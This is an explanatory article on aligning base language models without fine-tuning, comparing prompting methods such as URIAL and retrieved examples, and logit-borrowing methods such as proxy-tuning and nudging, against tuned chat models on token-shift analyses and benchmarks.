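# Aligning language models without tuning them: how close prompts and borrowed logits come to fine-tuned chat models

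## Base models, chat models and the terms of the comparison

Tuning-free alignment makes a language model behave like a chat assistant without changing the model. A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the weights until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This produces a tuned model, which usually has "chat" or "instruct" in its name.

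Since 2023 several research groups have argued that a base model can get most of the second stage's effect without going through it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, reported that a short set of instructions and three example answers could make a strong base model perform as well as its tuned counterpart, or better. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, reported results comparable to those of large tuned models when a small tuned model wrote roughly a tenth of the text and a large base model wrote the rest. Whether such claims hold depends a good deal on what the scores measure.

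In most of this literature, "alignment" means following instructions in the manner of a helpful and harmless assistant. Fei and colleagues note that they use the word mainly for instruction following and leave aside the broader sense of conforming to human values. A base model that passes tests of alignment in this sense has become responsive, orderly and polite, but that is weak evidence about how it would behave in untested situations.

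### How a model turns scores into text

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are mostly whole words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*. At each step the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

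p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7. This is why one can steer a model by doing arithmetic on its logits.

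The program then uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities: the program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a lower temperature favors the most probable tokens more strongly. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 67 to 87 percent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51 percent. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

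Decoding settings vary from paper to paper. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, while *In-Context Alignment* (2023), an earlier experiment with prompting the base version of Meta's Llama 2, used sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Small differences between scores from different papers therefore deserve little weight.

### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining trains a model to continue a document plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a question isn't always an answer. In an exam paper or a list of essay topics, more questions may follow. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a tuned version of GPT-3, shows this happening with the untuned model. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it returned four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang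 and evolution.

Lin and colleagues sort the failures of base models into four patterns:

- The model repeats the question.
- It invents further questions.
- It adds context around the question.
- It does answer, but incoherently or unhelpfully.

A base model may also fail to stop after answering correctly and go on to write the user's next message. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic left base models without a prompt out of a comparison of models in live conversations. Such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the marker that ends a turn, according to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

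The fourth pattern is the hardest to spot automatically, because the output does contain an answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows a case with LLaMA-13B, a base model. After a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. The model's first item is "increasing the money supply". The second repeats that phrase and adds a lower discount rate, and the third combines the earlier phrases again.

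### Two ways of training, and one of prompting

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The model learns to answer instructions with the kind of response found in those examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes next in the classic recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-3. First, 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000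 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer recipes replace the reward model with an automatic check, so that a maths answer, for example, earns a reward only if it is right.

In in-context learning, the user puts instructions or worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues from them with its weights unchanged. Askell and colleagues illustrate how this differs from fine-tuning with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt assigns very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't assign 64 high probability when it starts from an empty prompt, though it quickly picks up the pattern once the prompt contains the start of a count. In their notation, a prompt C makes the model produce text from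 P(X|C), the distribution of text given C, whereas fine-tuning on C shifts P(X), the distribution of text in general.

In an early test from 2022, the OpenAI team also measured how much a prompt could help. Their labelers preferred the largest tuned model's output to that of the same-size plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time. When GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71 percent. Equal preference would be 50 percent, so the prompt closed two-fifths of the gap.

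### What tuning costs

Computing time is the easiest part of tuning to measure. The Allen Institute for AI tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final reinforcement learning run for the largest, with 405 billion parameters (weights), took 46 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, or 11,776 processor-hours. The team stopped this run early because it ran short of compute. The reward came from automatically checked answers, although Fei and colleagues cite the figure for RLHF. The equivalent run for the 8-billion-parameter model took 520 processor-hours. The process has to be repeated for each model size and each new generation of base models.

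Human judgement costs money too. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons between pairs of responses for its 2022 assistant, going by the dataset sizes in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tuning can also make a model worse. Lin and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on machine-written instructions cut its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3.

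However, tuning takes much less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI reported that tuning GPT-3 took less than 2 percent of the compute and data used to pretrain it. A company that has just paid for pretraining therefore has little reason to skip tuning. Avoiding tuning matters more to a university group that downloads a large base model and cannot afford to tune it, or to a developer who wants to know halfway through pretraining how good an assistant the model would make. Outsiders cannot tune some models at all, because the owners keep the weights closed.

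### Two cheaper routes

The first route is in-context alignment, which uses a prompt to make a base model act as an assistant. The prompt typically contains a description of a helpful and careful assistant, a few sample questions with model answers, and then the user's real question, so that the most plausible continuation is an answer in the same style. The examples can stay fixed for every user, or a search program can pick similar ones for each new question. The method requires no training and no access to the weights, only a base model that accepts a long enough prompt. However, the prompt takes up part of the model's limited input and adds computation, although software can store and reuse the computation for a fixed prompt.

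In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put a 4,600-word prompt in front of base models with up to 52 billion parameters. It consisted of 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. On programming tasks, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest better. The researchers still expected prompting to have limits. They argued that a prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training data, so that it seems honest but, for instance, implies that it can book a flight.

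They also made the prompt's effect permanent through "context distillation", which trains the model so that its predictions without the prompt match the original model's predictions with it. This is technically a form of tuning because it changes the weights, but it needs no human feedback. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 percent of the time. According to Bai and colleagues, a distilled 52-billion-parameter model was the only one available for collecting feedback when Anthropic began its RLHF project. Every RLHF model in the project started from a distilled one. Anthropic thus treated the prompt as a first step towards tuning, while the papers of 2023 proposed to stop at the prompt.

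The second route borrows the effect of tuning from a smaller model. Proxy-tuning uses a small model in both its base and tuned versions, and a large base model with the same vocabulary. At every step, all three compute logits for the next token. Subtracting the small base model's logits from the small tuned model's shows which tokens tuning made more likely, and by how much. Proxy-tuning adds that difference to the large base model's logits and then applies softmax as usual. This is meant to combine the large model's knowledge with the assistant's manner captured by the small pair. The large model's weights don't change, but the developer must be able to read and alter its logits and run three models at once. The nudging method of Fei and colleagues is simpler. A small tuned model, called the guide model, supplies a word wherever the large base model's prediction is uncertain.

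### How the benchmarks score an answer

MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, tests conversation with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. A judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, scores each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 as judge agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, though judge models have biases.

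AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval score a model by its win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers its answer to a fixed reference model's answer to the same instruction. A score of 50 percent means parity with the reference model, so its significance depends on how good that model is. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), simulated judges ranked training methods almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But they put ChatGPT well ahead of a small RLHF model, with win rates of 61.4 and 46.8 percent, while humans rated the small model slightly higher. Such errors matter here because claims about alignment without tuning mostly compare particular pairs of models, and a judge can misorder a pair even when its overall ranking is nearly right.

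GSM8K and MMLU scores are based on correct answers, with no credit for tone or layout. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, and the usual scoring program compares the last number in the response with the known solution. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects.

The two kinds of score can rank models differently. Lambert and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model scores higher than Meta's tuned model of the same size on AlpacaEval 2 (34.5 percent to 24.2 percent) but lower on MMLU (68.2 to 71.2).

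The prompt format matters as much as the benchmark. The standard version of MMLU puts five solved questions before each test question, which shows even a base model what an answer looks like. When Fei and colleagues gave only an instruction, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 17.7 percent and the tuned version scored 75.1 percent. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so much of the base model's failure must come from not giving a usable answer.

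Such low starting points affect a common summary of results, the share of the gap closed, which is the method's gain over a starting model divided by the tuned model's gain over the same starting model. A method that reached 60 percent on this test would have closed 74 percent of the gap measured from the base model. It would have closed 14 percent measured from the 2-billion-parameter tuned Gemma, which could serve as the guide model and already scores 57.5 percent on its own.

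## The finding that tuning changes few tokens

In May 2023, researchers at Meta and three universities tested how little tuning a strong base model needs (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *LIMA*). They tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens. They used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning or human preference data.

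Three-quarters of the examples came from the web: 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of short fiction from Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 responses themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took the remaining 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than the fifth model, a LLaMA model of the same size that the team had tuned on 52,000 examples.

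### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues saw this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", they wrote, while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. A base model can continue text as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply, and on this view tuning mostly makes it produce the helpful reply. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

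Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. In live conversation, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns, having been trained on 1,000 examples that included no dialogues. A new version trained with 30 added dialogues failed on only 1 of 46. The researchers argued that so few dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

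This evidence is indirect. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will suffice, but they might also suffice because a large model learns new behaviour quickly. The crowd workers also chose the answer they preferred, which doesn't separately test whether it was correct. LIMA was weaker on safety too. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The team acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

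### Comparing two models token by token

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the models' token probabilities. They compared base models with tuned models made from them, in three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question by greedy decoding, producing the tokens o(1), o(2), o(3) and so on.
2. For each position t, the researchers give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, up to o(t−1).
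3. The base model computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers sort the tokens by probability and record the rank of o(t), the token that the tuned model chose.

A position is "unshifted" if the token has rank 1, meaning both models have the same first choice. It is "marginal" if the token has rank 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who created Superman. The tuned Llama 2 model names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", it gives "artists" a probability of 48 percent and "writers" 45 percent. The base model ranks "writers" first, with 58 percent, and "artists" third, with 13 percent, so the position counts as marginal, although either word would fit.

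Across 1,000 test instructions, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. Two other pairs gave similar results:

| Base model | Tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B (supervised fine-tuning) | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
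| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct (supervised fine-tuning) | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted tokens at 5 to 7 percent in their text, a slightly narrower range than in their figures. Fei and colleagues later applied the same cut-off to larger model pairs, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, when they designed nudging.

The frequently shifted tokens are mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open it politely, "Here" and "including" introduce lists, and "Remember" begins a closing reminder. Others, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", belong to warnings and refusals. Factual content mostly falls at unshifted positions. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, for example, the base model's first choices include "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

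The difference between the models also shrinks as the answer goes on. The researchers tracked the base model's rank and probability for each token the tuned model chose, along with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Soon after the fifth token, the base model ranks the tuned model's choice better than fifth on average. Towards the end of an answer, the probability it gives that choice can come close to 1.

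However, the two models received slightly different inputs. Lin and colleagues note in an appendix that each tuned model got its official chat template, which for Llama 2 Chat included a system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. The base model got a plain template with headings for the query and the answer. Some of the shifts towards polite and cautious words may therefore come from the system prompt, in which case the figures overstate what tuning changed. The choice of questions also affects the figures, because 200 of the 1,000 instructions tested safety and would have drawn many refusals.

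### The step from few changed tokens to no tuning

From these findings Lin and colleagues went on to question whether tuning is necessary. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Tuning changes the choice of token at only a small share of positions.
2. The tokens that change mostly carry style and safety wording, while the knowledge in an answer sits at positions that stay the same.
3. Changing a few tokens of this kind is a small change to the model.
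4. Given suitable text to continue from, a base model behaves much like the tuned model.

If all four premises hold, a well-written prompt should be able to replace much of tuning. The researchers state the first, second and fourth as findings. The third is implicit in their remark that tuning affects only a very minor part of the base model. They treated the conclusion as an open question and wrote a prompt called URIAL to test it.

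The premise that few tokens change is well supported, although "few" depends on the cut-off. If 7 percent of tokens are shifted, a 200-token answer contains about 14 shifted tokens and, at the rates in the table, 25 to 29 marginal ones. A base model using greedy decoding would therefore have picked a different token in about 40 places.

### Continuing an answer and starting one

Those 40 differences can't add up in the token comparison, because at each position the researchers set aside the base model's choice and continue with the tuned model's token. A base model writing alone has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

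The base model is most likely to go wrong at the start of a response, where it differs most from the tuned model. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model fluently answers the dog question after the words "Thank you for asking! The". But "Thank" is among the tokens that tuning shifts most often in Llama 2 Chat, so the base model would often have started differently, perhaps by repeating the question.

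The difference between the models probably shrinks along the answer for a similar reason. By the hundredth token, the base model has 99 tokens of an assistant's prose in its context, and the most plausible continuation is more prose in the same style. Pretraining alone would produce this effect. The effect shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer to a particular question when given the beginning.

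This weakens the premise that suitable text makes a base model behave like the tuned one. The suitable text in the experiment was the tuned model's own answer to the same question. Whoever writes a fixed prompt doesn't know what the user will ask, and the prompt has to work from the first token of the answer. A base model that chooses different tokens from the tuned model may still reach a good answer. Token ranks don't show whether it does, so testing this requires letting the base model write whole answers and scoring them.

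### What a few tokens can decide

It is more doubtful that changing a few tokens amounts to a small change, because half a dozen tokens in a 200-token answer can make the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of a set of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its answer began with a short apology and refusal. The base model could continue a refusal well but seldom started one.

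Whether a model stops can depend on a single token, the marker that ends an answer. This token is only 1 in 200, but a base model that fails to produce it may go on to write the user's next message. The marker comes first in the lists of frequently shifted tokens for all three model pairs. The template may explain part of this shift, because it encloses the answer in delimiters that the base model might close before stopping.

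The best evidence on importance comes from mathematical reasoning. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They measured the difference between base and trained model at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

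P and Q are the two models' probability distributions for the next token, and M is their average. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. It was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, a restrictive recipe, and at more than 83 percent for the version trained with DAPO, a less restrictive one.

The team then swapped tokens between the models on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In one direction, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model supplied the token. In the other direction, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied tokens at those points. The percentages in brackets are shares of all tokens in a solution:

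| Trained model | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
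| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing 4 to 8 percent of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to gain everything that training had added, and replacing 5 to 10 percent of the trained model's tokens with the base model's was enough to lose it. The base model's substitutes mostly looked sensible, and a human reader would often have found them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. The result also supports methods that avoid tuning, since the base model produced more than nine-tenths of the tokens in the successful solutions. But the trained model was still needed to identify the critical positions and supply the tokens there.

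Even where the base and trained models clearly diverged, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues would have classed those positions as unshifted or marginal, so comparing only ranks would have missed most of these differences.

The number of shifted tokens also doesn't show what kind of training a model has had. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same rank categories to mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted, almost the same as for the chat models of 2023. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task changed far less. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports that after reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model's tokens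 had moved by an average of only 0.98 places in the base model's ranking. A low count therefore doesn't show that a change is superficial, since by that standard reinforcement learning for mathematics would be more superficial than chat tuning.

### Style words that do some of the reasoning

The word lists also make the division between style and knowledge look cleaner than it is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, extended the comparison to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked how often smaller models would have chosen the same token. The mismatches were concentrated at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues describe these as matters of style, but "wait" can introduce a check that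 finds an error, and "alternatively" can introduce a second way of solving the problem.

The decline along the answer did not hold for these models either. Between an ordinary tuned model and its base model, mismatches fell and stayed low, as in the 2023 analysis. Between the large reasoning model and a small base or instruction-tuned model, the mismatch rate fell to about 20 percent of tokens, then rose again and stayed near 30 percent. The small models had 1.5 billion parameters, so their size could explain some of the gap. However, a reasoning model of the same size agreed closely with the large one throughout, which suggests that the type of training mattered more.

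Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

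## Alignment by prompt

Two projects in 2023 tested how well prompting alone could align a base model. In August, *In-Context Alignment*, by Xiaochuang Han of the University of Washington, retrieved new example answers for each question. In December, Lin and colleagues used the same three examples for every question.

### New examples for every question

Han used the base version of Llama 2 and 9,716 opening prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of assistant conversations. ChatGPT wrote one answer to each prompt, so that the answers would have a more consistent style. The method handles each question in four steps:

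1. A search program looks for the stored prompts closest in meaning to the question.
2. It collects those prompts and their answers, most similar first, until the next one would take the total past 3,000 tokens. It skips any example longer than 500 tokens.
3. It arranges the examples so that the most similar one comes last, directly before the user's question.
4. The base model continues the text with an answer. The software cuts it off if it begins to write another question.

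An average of 9.4 examples fit into the prompt. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that LIMA had also been compared with. The 13-billion-parameter base model won 11.4 percent of the comparisons without examples and 78.4 percent with them. Meta's chat model of the same size won 84.1 percent, so the examples closed 92 percent of the gap.

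The gap between the base model with examples and the chat model was wider against ChatGPT, a stronger opponent. The base model with examples won or drew 38 percent of comparisons, while the chat model won or drew 58 percent. The 70-billion-parameter base model with examples reached 53.7 percent, but nearly two-thirds of those results were draws. ChatGPT had written the example answers, so some of the draws may come from the model copying ChatGPT's style.

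When Han replaced the retrieved examples with random ones from the same collection, the win rate against text-davinci-003 fell to 62.9 percent. Han concluded that the examples should suit the question. But random examples still produced 51.5 of the 67 points gained, so most of the benefit came from showing the model good answers, whether or not they suited the question. The base model also mattered, as the older Llama 1 had room for only 3.2 examples on average and won 36.7 percent.

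Retrieval makes the assistant's behaviour depend on what the search finds. When Han asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the model sometimes declined and sometimes complied. ChatGPT had refused the two most similar stored prompts but answered the next three normally, and Han suspected this mixture caused the inconsistency.

On the other hand, developers can read the retrieved examples and see what may have influenced an answer. One copy of the weights can also serve several kinds of assistant, because changing the examples changes the style.

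### One prompt for every question

URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". Its prompt contains a system message and three examples, and is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long. It is about a seventh as long as the prompt Askell and colleagues wrote two years earlier.

The system message first introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explains which headings mark the queries and answers. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, rules out false or harmful content, and allows refusals on controversial topics. Lin and colleagues adapted much of this from the system prompt for Llama 2 Chat. The message also calls for answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging. The researchers later scored answers on clarity, depth and engagement, so the prompt described much of what the judge would score.

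The three examples are:

- a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole the user's money
- a role-playing question, in which the assistant is a detective who must get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights
- a question about common types of renewable energy.

The detective and energy answers have the same structure. Both open with a greeting and restate the question to introduce the answer. They then give a numbered list, where each item has a short topic, a colon and some details, and end with a brief summary or reminder and an offer of further help. A plain answer to the energy question might just list solar energy, wind energy and so on.

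Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked the answers a base model gave after plain examples, even when the facts were right. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave better-organised and more polite answers, often as lists, and the researchers imitated that style in their own examples. They also included some of the style words that tuning makes more likely.

The answer to the torture question shows the base model how to refuse and what to offer instead. It expresses sympathy, declines to help, suggests talking to someone the user trusts or reporting a crime to the authorities, and closes by warning that violence can have serious consequences for both people.

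Using the same prompt every time also saves computation. A language model computes intermediate results for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. URIAL's prompt always comes before the user's question, so the results for the prompt are the same for every request. The software can compute them once, store them and start each new request at the question.

Retrieved examples change with the question, so the model has to process them anew each time, up to 3,000 tokens in Han's version. The Allen Institute for AI, where Lin and colleagues ran the project, lists this as the limit on retrieval's efficiency. Even a stored prompt adds some computation, because the model uses the stored results for every token it generates. URIAL also takes up a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window.

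### A test with a thousand instructions

To compare these methods, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called just-eval-instruct. It has 420 instructions from AlpacaEval, 300 from LIMA, 80 from MT-Bench and 100 from each of two sets of harmful requests. The 800 ordinary instructions cover everyday advice, writing, role-playing, science, maths and coding, among other things.

For each ordinary instruction, GPT-4 reads one model's answer and scores it from 1 to 5 on five aspects, with a short reason for each score:

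- helpfulness: how well the answer addresses the request
- clarity: how well organised and coherent it is
- factuality: how accurate its information is
- depth: how thorough and detailed it is
- engagement: how natural and human-like it sounds in conversation.

ChatGPT scores the answers to the 200 harmful requests on safety alone, from 1 to 5. The overall score is the mean of the scores on the six aspects. GPT-4 gets no reference answer, so its factuality scores depend on its own knowledge and the errors it detects.

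To check GPT-4 as a judge, annotators reviewed a sample of its explanations and approved 94.1 percent of them. People also chose between pairs of answers, and their choices agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8 percent of the time.

### The original results

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three simpler prompts. One contained only headings for the query and the answer, and another added a few fixed examples in a plain style. The third used examples retrieved from about 800,000 instruction–answer pairs, a far larger collection than Han's. The table gives the overall scores:

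| Base model | Headings only | Plain examples | Retrieved examples | URIAL | Official tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.72 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | – | – | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With Llama 2 7B, URIAL closed 91 percent of the gap between the headings-only prompt and the chat model. Retrieval closed 52 percent and plain examples 18 percent. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from the safety score, which is unsurprising because one of URIAL's three examples was a refusal. On the other five aspects, URIAL averaged 4.34 and retrieval 4.03.

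With the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. Longer answers don't explain the result for Llama 2 70B, because URIAL's averaged 171 words and the chat model's 258. With Mistral, URIAL's answers were longer, averaging 186 words against 155. The researchers ran both 70-billion-parameter models with each weight compressed to 4 bits. They also penalized repetition only in the base models, which may explain part of URIAL's success.

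Llama 2 70B with URIAL scored within 0.01 of ChatGPT and 0.06 of the later GPT-4 version. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good models apart.

Human annotators also compared answers to a random sample of 100 instructions. They preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20 percent of cases and the tuned Mistral in 8.9 percent. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 16.5 and 8.4 percent. The rest were ties, so the results mainly suggest that the two approaches perform about equally well.

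On AlpacaEval, the prompted models' advantage lay more in presentation and detail than in accuracy. According to AI2, Llama 2 70B with URIAL beat the chat model on depth in 48 percent of cases and lost in 36 percent. On factuality, each won 9.4 percent of cases. Mistral with URIAL also led on depth, but on factuality it lost slightly more often than it won.

The ranking also changed under another judge. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, rescored URIAL with a newer and stricter version of GPT-4, leaving out safety:

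| Base model | URIAL, 2023 judge | Tuned, 2023 judge | URIAL, 2024 judge | Tuned, 2024 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.58 | 4.38 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.69 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.07 |

The 2023 columns average the same five aspects from Lin and colleagues' results. In 2024, the tuned version of each base model scored higher than the prompted version. Other details of the setup also differed, including the system prompts for the tuned models. Still, a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 that disappears in a repeat is weak evidence that prompting is better than tuning, and stronger evidence that the two were close on this benchmark. In both years, a prompt of about a thousand tokens brought the base models at least most of the way to the tuned models' scores.

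### Which parts of the prompt matter

Lin and colleagues varied the number of examples. With only the renewable energy example, the prompt shrank to 543 tokens and Llama 2 70B still scored 4.62. With eight examples, including new ones on maths, coding and poetry, the prompt grew to 2,026 tokens. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 4.33 to 4.37, but only because its safety score improved, as its scores on the other five aspects all fell. Mistral's score barely changed, from 4.63 to 4.62, and it scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples.

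Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, removed parts of the URIAL prompt in turn. They tested Llama 2 base models on 200 instructions from just-eval-instruct, half of them about safety, with GPT-4o as judge. In the table, "headings" means the labels and symbols that separate queries from answers:

| Parts of the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, system message and examples | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
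| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Headings and system message | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System message only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Headings only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| User's question alone | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

The examples accounted for most of the improvement. Even the smallest model with examples outscored the largest model without them. When there were no examples, the system message helped a good deal in all but one case. Given a prompt without headings or examples, the 70-billion-parameter model produced extremely short outputs, which may explain its score of 1.74.

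Huang and colleagues also kept the three questions but replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models then did worse, while the largest model mostly did better. The wording of the examples can therefore matter, even though Mistral did equally well with the other set of three examples.

Style accounts for part of this effect. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured it by having a base model answer 50 questions with and without a given example in the prompt. A judge model scored both answers. The "value impact" of example c on an aspect v, such as clarity, is the average change in the score:

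impact(c, v) = (1/50) Σ [v(answer to q with c) − v(answer to q without c)]

The sum runs over the 50 questions q. The researchers took the 20 most effective examples from a public set of conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in several styles. These are the average effects over all six aspects:

| Style of the example answers | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Original | +0.18 |
| Introduction, numbered steps and summary | +0.18 |
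| Longer | +0.37 |
| More human tone | +0.54 |
| All three changes | +1.02 |

On its own, the numbered structure, which resembles URIAL's, made answers more helpful and clearer but less deep and engaging, so the average score didn't change. It raised the average only when combined with greater length and a warmer tone. Because GPT-4o both rewrote the examples and judged the answers, it may have favoured its own way of writing.

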